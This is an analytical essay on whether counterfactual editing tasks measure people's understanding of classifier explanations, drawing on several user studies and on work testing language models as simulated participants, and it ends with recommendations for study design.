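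Across all tasks, the simulations predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven of these held for participants as a whole and 13 for the better half of each group, and none was reversed. The figure of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups had a median of ten people, so the better half was only about five. Dropping everyone who did badly also makes the remaining scores more alike, which makes differences look more significant. In addition, the researchers had picked many of the test questions because the simulations showed an effect on them. Still, the results suggest that the simulated users resemble people who have found a good way to use the explanation, but a test with lay users also has to account for those who haven't.

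### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers can give a language model the instructions and explanation much as they would give them to a participant, so they don't have to build or train a proxy for each task. But the model may already have enough information to answer without the explanation.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) had four language models predict how classifiers would label texts, such as film reviews. The classifiers were right about half of the texts and wrong about the other half, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's decisions. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Apparently, many of the texts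 that misled the classifiers also misled the language models.

Adding explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators and lowered those of the fourth. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

One remedy is to hide the class names, as the wine study did with Type 1 and Type 2, but this creates another shortcut. The researchers invented an "explanation" that only reveals which real class each label stands for. It beat all the genuine concept-based explanations, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. The gains were also clearest where the classes were hard to tell apart. Simulators may still use explanations, but a high score doesn't prove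 that they do.

A language model could probably use the same shortcuts on the wine task. The data are public and may well have been in its training set. Unlike most participants, it could also infer from the attribute names which type is the better wine.

Explanations can also change a stronger model's predictions without improving them. In *Would this change your answer?*, tools that read a model's internal activity influenced Claude Opus 4.8's predictions about that model but didn't make them more accurate overall.

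Hong and Roth compared language models with people. When explanations were added, the accuracy of 28 participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the study's 700 answers in each condition were independent, this difference would be less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy of the weaker of two language models rose by about 31 percentage points, and that of the stronger one by about 15. The scoring may explain part of this contrast, because the models could apparently decline to guess, which would have lowered their scores without explanations. Even so, a designer who relied on the models would have expected explanations to help people far more than they did.

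The language models also matched people's yes-or-no answers only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Two people don't always agree either, so the fair benchmark is how often they do. But with two possible answers, 60% isn't far above chance.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that language models can copy people's outward behaviour but lack separate, adjustable parts for memory or effort. They suggest using a language model inside the controller to supply the background knowledge that CoXAM now gets from four datasets.

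None of these studies had a language model edit cases in place of a lay user. To stand in for the people in the wine experiment, a model would have to succeed about as often as they did with each explanation, and fail on the same wines for similar reasons. A capable model instructed only to flip the decision might succeed more often than people did with either explanation, which would make it a poor substitute for them.

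## What a score on this task shows about understanding

The argument for using edits to measure understanding is that people who understand a classifier know what its decisions depend on, so they can change a case to flip the decision. People who don't understand it will usually choose the wrong attribute, change it in the wrong direction or change it too little. Someone who flips many decisions therefore probably understands the classifier.

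A score is stronger evidence of understanding when people who understand the classifier flip many more cases than people who don't. Suppose the first group flips 50% of cases and the second flips 20%. In a session of 40 cases, they would average 20 and 8 flips. Luck typically changes a person's total by only about three, so the score separates the groups well. But if people could flip 45% of cases using a trick that requires no understanding, they would average 18 flips, and the score would be almost useless for telling them apart from people who understand the classifier.

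Slack and colleagues make a more modest claim for their own tasks. They argue that a model shouldn't be called interpretable if people can't work out how a small change to the input affects its output, but that being able to do this is only a minimum requirement. They give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to argue that small changes in a client's details would change a computer-generated risk score. A lawyer who can't do this doesn't understand the score well enough. Even this claim holds only when people see the model itself, as they did in that study. Participants in the wine study could also fail because their explainer was wrong.

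### Flipping decisions with a single fact

In the wine example, a participant can score highly knowing only that more alcohol favours Type 2. Suppose the classifier behaves exactly like the invented weighted sum, the three attributes vary evenly and independently, and half of the test wines belong to each type. The participant always drags the alcohol slider all the way to one end. Raising alcohol to 12% flips every Type 1 wine, as noted earlier, and lowering it to 9.3% flips about 70% of Type 2 wines, so the participant's accuracy is about 85%.

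A participant who knows the explanation much better can easily get a lower accuracy score than one who knows a single fact and ignores the instruction to make small changes. If the better-informed participant stops each edit right at the explainer's boundary, only about half of the edits may flip the decision.

Knowing which attribute is most powerful is a kind of understanding, and it may be enough for someone who just wants a different decision. But this participant couldn't tell how much alcohol a particular wine needs, or what to do if the alcohol couldn't change. Researchers could test for this by locking the alcohol slider in some trials. They could also check whether a participant makes larger changes to wines further from the boundary, as someone who understood how the attributes offset each other would.

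### Failing with a good grasp of the explanation

Pinto and Paquette point out that counterfactual simulation tests at once whether an explanation describes the model correctly (faithfulness) and whether people can understand it (intelligibility). A low score therefore doesn't show which is missing.

In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' simulation of users, the success rates on wines imply that at most 54% of the threshold edits that worked on the tree also worked on the network (33.2 / 61.3). For inverse calculation with the weights, the corresponding maximum is 83%. So two people who understood their explanations equally well could get very different scores because one had a tree and the other had weights.

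Scoring every edit against both the classifier and the explainer would help to show why an edit failed. If an edit flips the explainer's prediction but not the classifier's, the participant could use the explanation, but the explanation was inaccurate for that case. If an edit flips neither prediction even though a flip was possible, that suggests a problem with the participant's reasoning.

### Is editing harder than predicting?

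Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are "inherently harder" than forward simulation. A plausible psychological reason is that a counterfactual requires people to think about more than one possibility and compare what happened with an alternative, as Warren and colleagues explain. They cite eye-tracking research in which people who heard a causal statement looked at only one picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. They also cite two studies in which people did worse on counterfactual questions than on predictions. But they warn that some work in this area has no control group, and much of it uses very few questions or participants.

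The alien study by Lage and colleagues has the better evidence of the two. Its participants worked with lists of if-then rules and answered three kinds of question. In prediction questions, they picked items that would satisfy an alien. In verification questions, they judged whether a suggested item would satisfy it. In counterfactual questions, they judged the effect of changing one observation.

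The researchers ran six experiments and recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, but kept only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Correct answers to counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, depending on the experiment. Participants rated the counterfactual questions as harder, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of answering these questions correctly were between 18% and 69% of their odds of predicting correctly. Someone who got 90% of the predictions right would therefore get between 62% and 86% of the counterfactual questions right. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in five of the six experiments.

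Guessing can't explain why people found the counterfactual questions harder than the predictions. The counterfactual questions had only two possible answers, while the predictions required ticking the right boxes in a list, so a guess was more likely to be right on the counterfactual questions. Tiredness can't explain much of the difference either, because the three kinds of question alternated throughout, although the counterfactual one always came last in each round.

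Verification makes an even better comparison because it also had two possible answers, equally often right. Judging by the study's regression coefficients, the odds of a correct counterfactual answer were only 10% to 42% of the odds for verification. Some of this gap is easy to explain, since a counterfactual question amounts to verifying the suggestion twice, before and after the change. If people get each verification right 95% of the time, their final answer is right when they get both right or both wrong:

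0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

This halves the odds, from 19 to 9.5. The odds fell by more than half in all six experiments, so the extra step probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty. People may also have trouble keeping the two versions of the case apart. However, participants only judged changes that the researchers had chosen, so the study can't show how hard it is to find a change.

The other study that Warren and colleagues cite did ask people to find an input change that would alter the model's output. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer, to explain unusually large errors in a model that forecasts its stores' monthly sales. Their explanation was a table of the five most important inputs, such as advertising costs. For each input, it gave the current value, the range in which the forecast would be reasonable, and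 whether sales rise or fall with that input.

Forty-four people, about half of them company staff and half from the University of Amsterdam, saw these tables. For two cases, they first predicted whether the forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% answered correctly each time. They then said how the inputs of another case would have to change to avoid a large error, and 75.0% got this right.

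The study can't establish that editing is harder than predicting. The gap of nine percentage points comes from four people, since 37 of the 44 were right on each prediction and 33 on the editing question. Everyone answered the same three questions, so the editing case may have been a harder one. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if only these four people got a given prediction right and the editing question wrong, and nobody did the reverse. Even then, a split this uneven would occur by chance 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time.

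The score also can't show that the tables helped anyone answer. Lucic and colleagues didn't ask the 31 people in the control group these questions, because people in a pilot test had found them confusing without an explanation. The tables listed the acceptable range for each input, so participants could largely read off what to change.

The large study by Slack and colleagues is evidence against a general rule. With decision trees and weighted sums, people did about as well on the second question, which slightly changed the input, as on the first. Accuracy dropped noticeably only with neural networks. Guessing would have given 50% on both questions. For the weighted sums and networks, participants could see their earlier calculations while answering the second question but had no blank fields for redoing them. They also spent much less time on it. This may have mattered most for the networks,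 which required the longest calculation.

Hase and Bansal also set up both tasks so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. Before seeing explanations, their participants answered correctly for 69.7% of ordinary inputs and 63.1% of altered ones. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the difference could be due to chance.

| Study | Model or condition | Predicting | Counterfactual task | What people did in the counterfactual task |
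|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | Judged a change |
| Slack and colleagues | Weighted sum | 63.7% | 62.3% | Judged a change |
| Slack and colleagues | Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | Judged a change |
| Hase and Bansal | Before explanations | 69.7% | 63.1% | Judged a change |
| Lucic and colleagues | Sales forecasts | 84.1% | 75.0% | Found a change |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Wines, weights | 72.3% (from memory) | 43.6% | Found a change |

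The gap is by far the largest in the wine study, but there the chance level and the best possible score for editing are unknown. If we knew them, we could calculate how much of the possible improvement over guessing people achieved:

adjusted score = (score − guessing) / (best possible score − guessing)

The weights group's adjusted score for predictions from memory is (72.3 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 45%. Suppose that random edits flip 20% of wines and that 75% of wines can be flipped with one edit. The group's adjusted score for editing is then (43.6 − 20) / (75 − 20), or 43%, almost the same as for predicting. If random edits flip 30% and every wine can be flipped, the adjusted score for editing is only 19%. The rules group looks worse at editing under both assumptions. But without the real values, we can't say whether the weights group found editing harder than predicting.

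The fixed order of the tasks, the lack of feedback on edits and the instruction to make small changes complicate the comparison further.

Editing can even be easier than predicting. A participant who knows only that more alcohol favours Type 2 could predict Type 2 whenever alcohol is above some cut-off. With the best possible cut-off, they would get about 78% of answers right on the same balanced set of wines. They could flip 85% of the decisions using the same fact, without having to learn a cut-off. It is therefore too strong to call editing "inherently" harder. The difficulty depends on which cases people get, how large a change they may make, and how closely the explanation matches the classifier.

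### Explanations that help and explanations that distract

For any task, researchers need to know how well people do without the explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people both without and with explanations. In the prediction test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, its true class, the model's decision and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's decision on the altered version twice, once without an explanation of the original decision and once with one.

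The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they had more technical training than most lay users. They worked with either film reviews or a table of personal details from which a model predicted income. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights for individual words or attributes
- Anchor, which gives a condition that almost guarantees the current decision
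- a series of small edits that leads to the other class
- a prototype, meaning a known case that the model treats as similar
- a combination of all four

Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on tables by 11.25 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.53 points. About one significant result could be expected by chance, so these two should count as leads rather than firm findings. The study also had no group that took the test twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice. However, several methods produced almost no change, which suggests that practice alone did little.

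One of their examples shows why a correct explanation may not help with a counterfactual question. The model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. In the altered review, the film was "teary", some other words had changed too, and the model switched to negative. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so participants had no information about what the model would do. Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. Someone who edits a case has the same problem, because knowing what is enough to keep a decision in place doesn't tell them what would change it.

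Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its decision. These ratings didn't predict whether they answered the counterfactual question correctly. For tables, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The combined explanation had one of the highest average ratings for tables (5.10) but raised accuracy on them by only 0.33 points. Lucic and colleagues found that their tables made people more likely to agree that they understood the model's large errors, but given these results, such agreement is weak evidence that they understood them.

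Explanations can also distract people from something they would otherwise have noticed. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. A neural network had to detect buses and trains. Participants saw an image, the network's decision, and a copy of the image with a large rectangle blurred, and judged whether the blur would change the decision. They studied 32 examples with answers, then answered 12 questions. All 42 people in the analysis had experience with machine learning.

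Participants without explanations were right 56.9% of the time. Groups given saliency maps were right 54.2% to 68.1% of the time, and none differed significantly from the group without explanations. Even maps that the researchers designed by hand to reveal the network's behaviour made no significant difference. But each group had only about six people, so the study could have missed quite large effects.

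If the network had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring never changed its decision. When asked to describe how the model worked, 5 of the 6 participants who had seen no explanations mentioned this pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 who had seen real saliency maps and 4 of the 12 who had seen hand-designed ones. If explanations made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the no-explanation and real-map groups would occur by chance in about two in a thousand studies, so small numbers alone probably don't explain it. But Im and colleagues picked out this pattern from free-text answers, so it is worth testing in a study where researchers decide beforehand what to look for.

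The participants' accounts suggest how the maps hindered them. Those who had a map for every image mostly described drawing a conclusion from each map. Only 1 of these 18 people mentioned comparing the image with similar examples, while 7 of the 18 who had seen maps only during training did. One person who had seen maps concluded that the network performed poorly on vehicles angled more than 45 degrees.

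Noticing the pattern didn't lead to a high score, though. Half of the test images contained no bus or train. If the network labelled most of these correctly, someone who applied the pattern and guessed on the rest would have been right about 75% of the time, well above the 56.9% scored by the group without explanations. Participants in that group may have worked out the pattern too late or used it inconsistently. Either way, you couldn't tell from their scores alone that they knew something true and useful about the network.

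### Does editing reveal partial knowledge?

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* argues for editing because it can detect partial knowledge. People who don't know how all the factors combine may still know a few that they can use in an edit. This fits the hotel-review result, where some explanations improved people's edits but none improved their predictions.

If predictions and edits always ranked explanations in the same order, researchers could use the prediction task, which is easier to run, and skip collecting edits. Lage and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of agreement between tasks, at least for judging changes. The features of a rule list that slowed people down on one kind of question generally slowed them down on the others too. Introducing new concepts had the largest effect, and repeating terms had the smallest.

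In Hase and Bansal's study, prototypes seemed to help people with counterfactual questions but not with predictions, where accuracy fell by 2.64 points. The two effects differ by about 12 points, just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation. They may differ because people could see the prototype during the counterfactual test but had to remember it during the prediction test. The result may therefore depend more on memory than on the kind of question.

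The hotel-review result is stronger evidence that editing can detect knowledge that prediction misses, though that knowledge may be very limited. A participant who has learned one effective word can insert it into every review, much as a wine participant can always drag the alcohol slider. Because partial knowledge can be enough to flip the decision, editing scores make it hard to distinguish partial from thorough knowledge.

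People may also have knowledge that shows up when they predict but not when they edit. Someone might predict well but edit badly because they recognise Type 2 wines by their resemblance to earlier ones without knowing which attribute matters. Giving the same people both tasks is better than arguing about which one measures understanding. A person who flips many decisions but predicts at chance has probably found a shortcut, and a researcher can check this by locking the attribute they rely on.

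### What a more convincing study would include

The most important addition is a group that gets the same practice and feedback but never sees an explanation. Lucic and colleagues had trouble asking their control group about large errors. This shouldn't be a problem with wines or mushrooms, since participants in the 2026 study edited half of their cases without an explanation on the screen.

The group has to be large enough to show a difference that matters. If people's success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as assumed earlier, then having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points at the usual cut-off requires

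2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² ≈ 63 people per group

With the stricter cut-off of .005 that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used, it takes about 107.

Before the study, the researchers should check every possible single edit to every wine. With six sliders and 100 positions each, this takes only 600 predictions per wine. They can then leave out wines that no single edit can flip, or include a few and let participants answer that no edit will work. The same predictions also give the success rate of random edits.

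A second baseline should be the success rate from always dragging the most powerful attribute's slider to the end. If participants don't beat it, their success rate is no evidence that they know about anything beyond that attribute's effect.

A study comparing editing with prediction should start all participants with the same learning phase, with feedback, so that they know enough about the classifier to do either task. Half should then edit first, and the other half should predict first. Neither task should give feedback, because otherwise people would keep learning in one task and not in the other.

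Researchers could also show each participant's edits to someone else with the same training, who would judge whether each edit flips the decision. With equal numbers of successful and failed edits, guessing would be right half the time. If the second person reliably recognised the edits that work, but participants rarely came up with one, the difficulty would be in finding a change rather than judging its effect.
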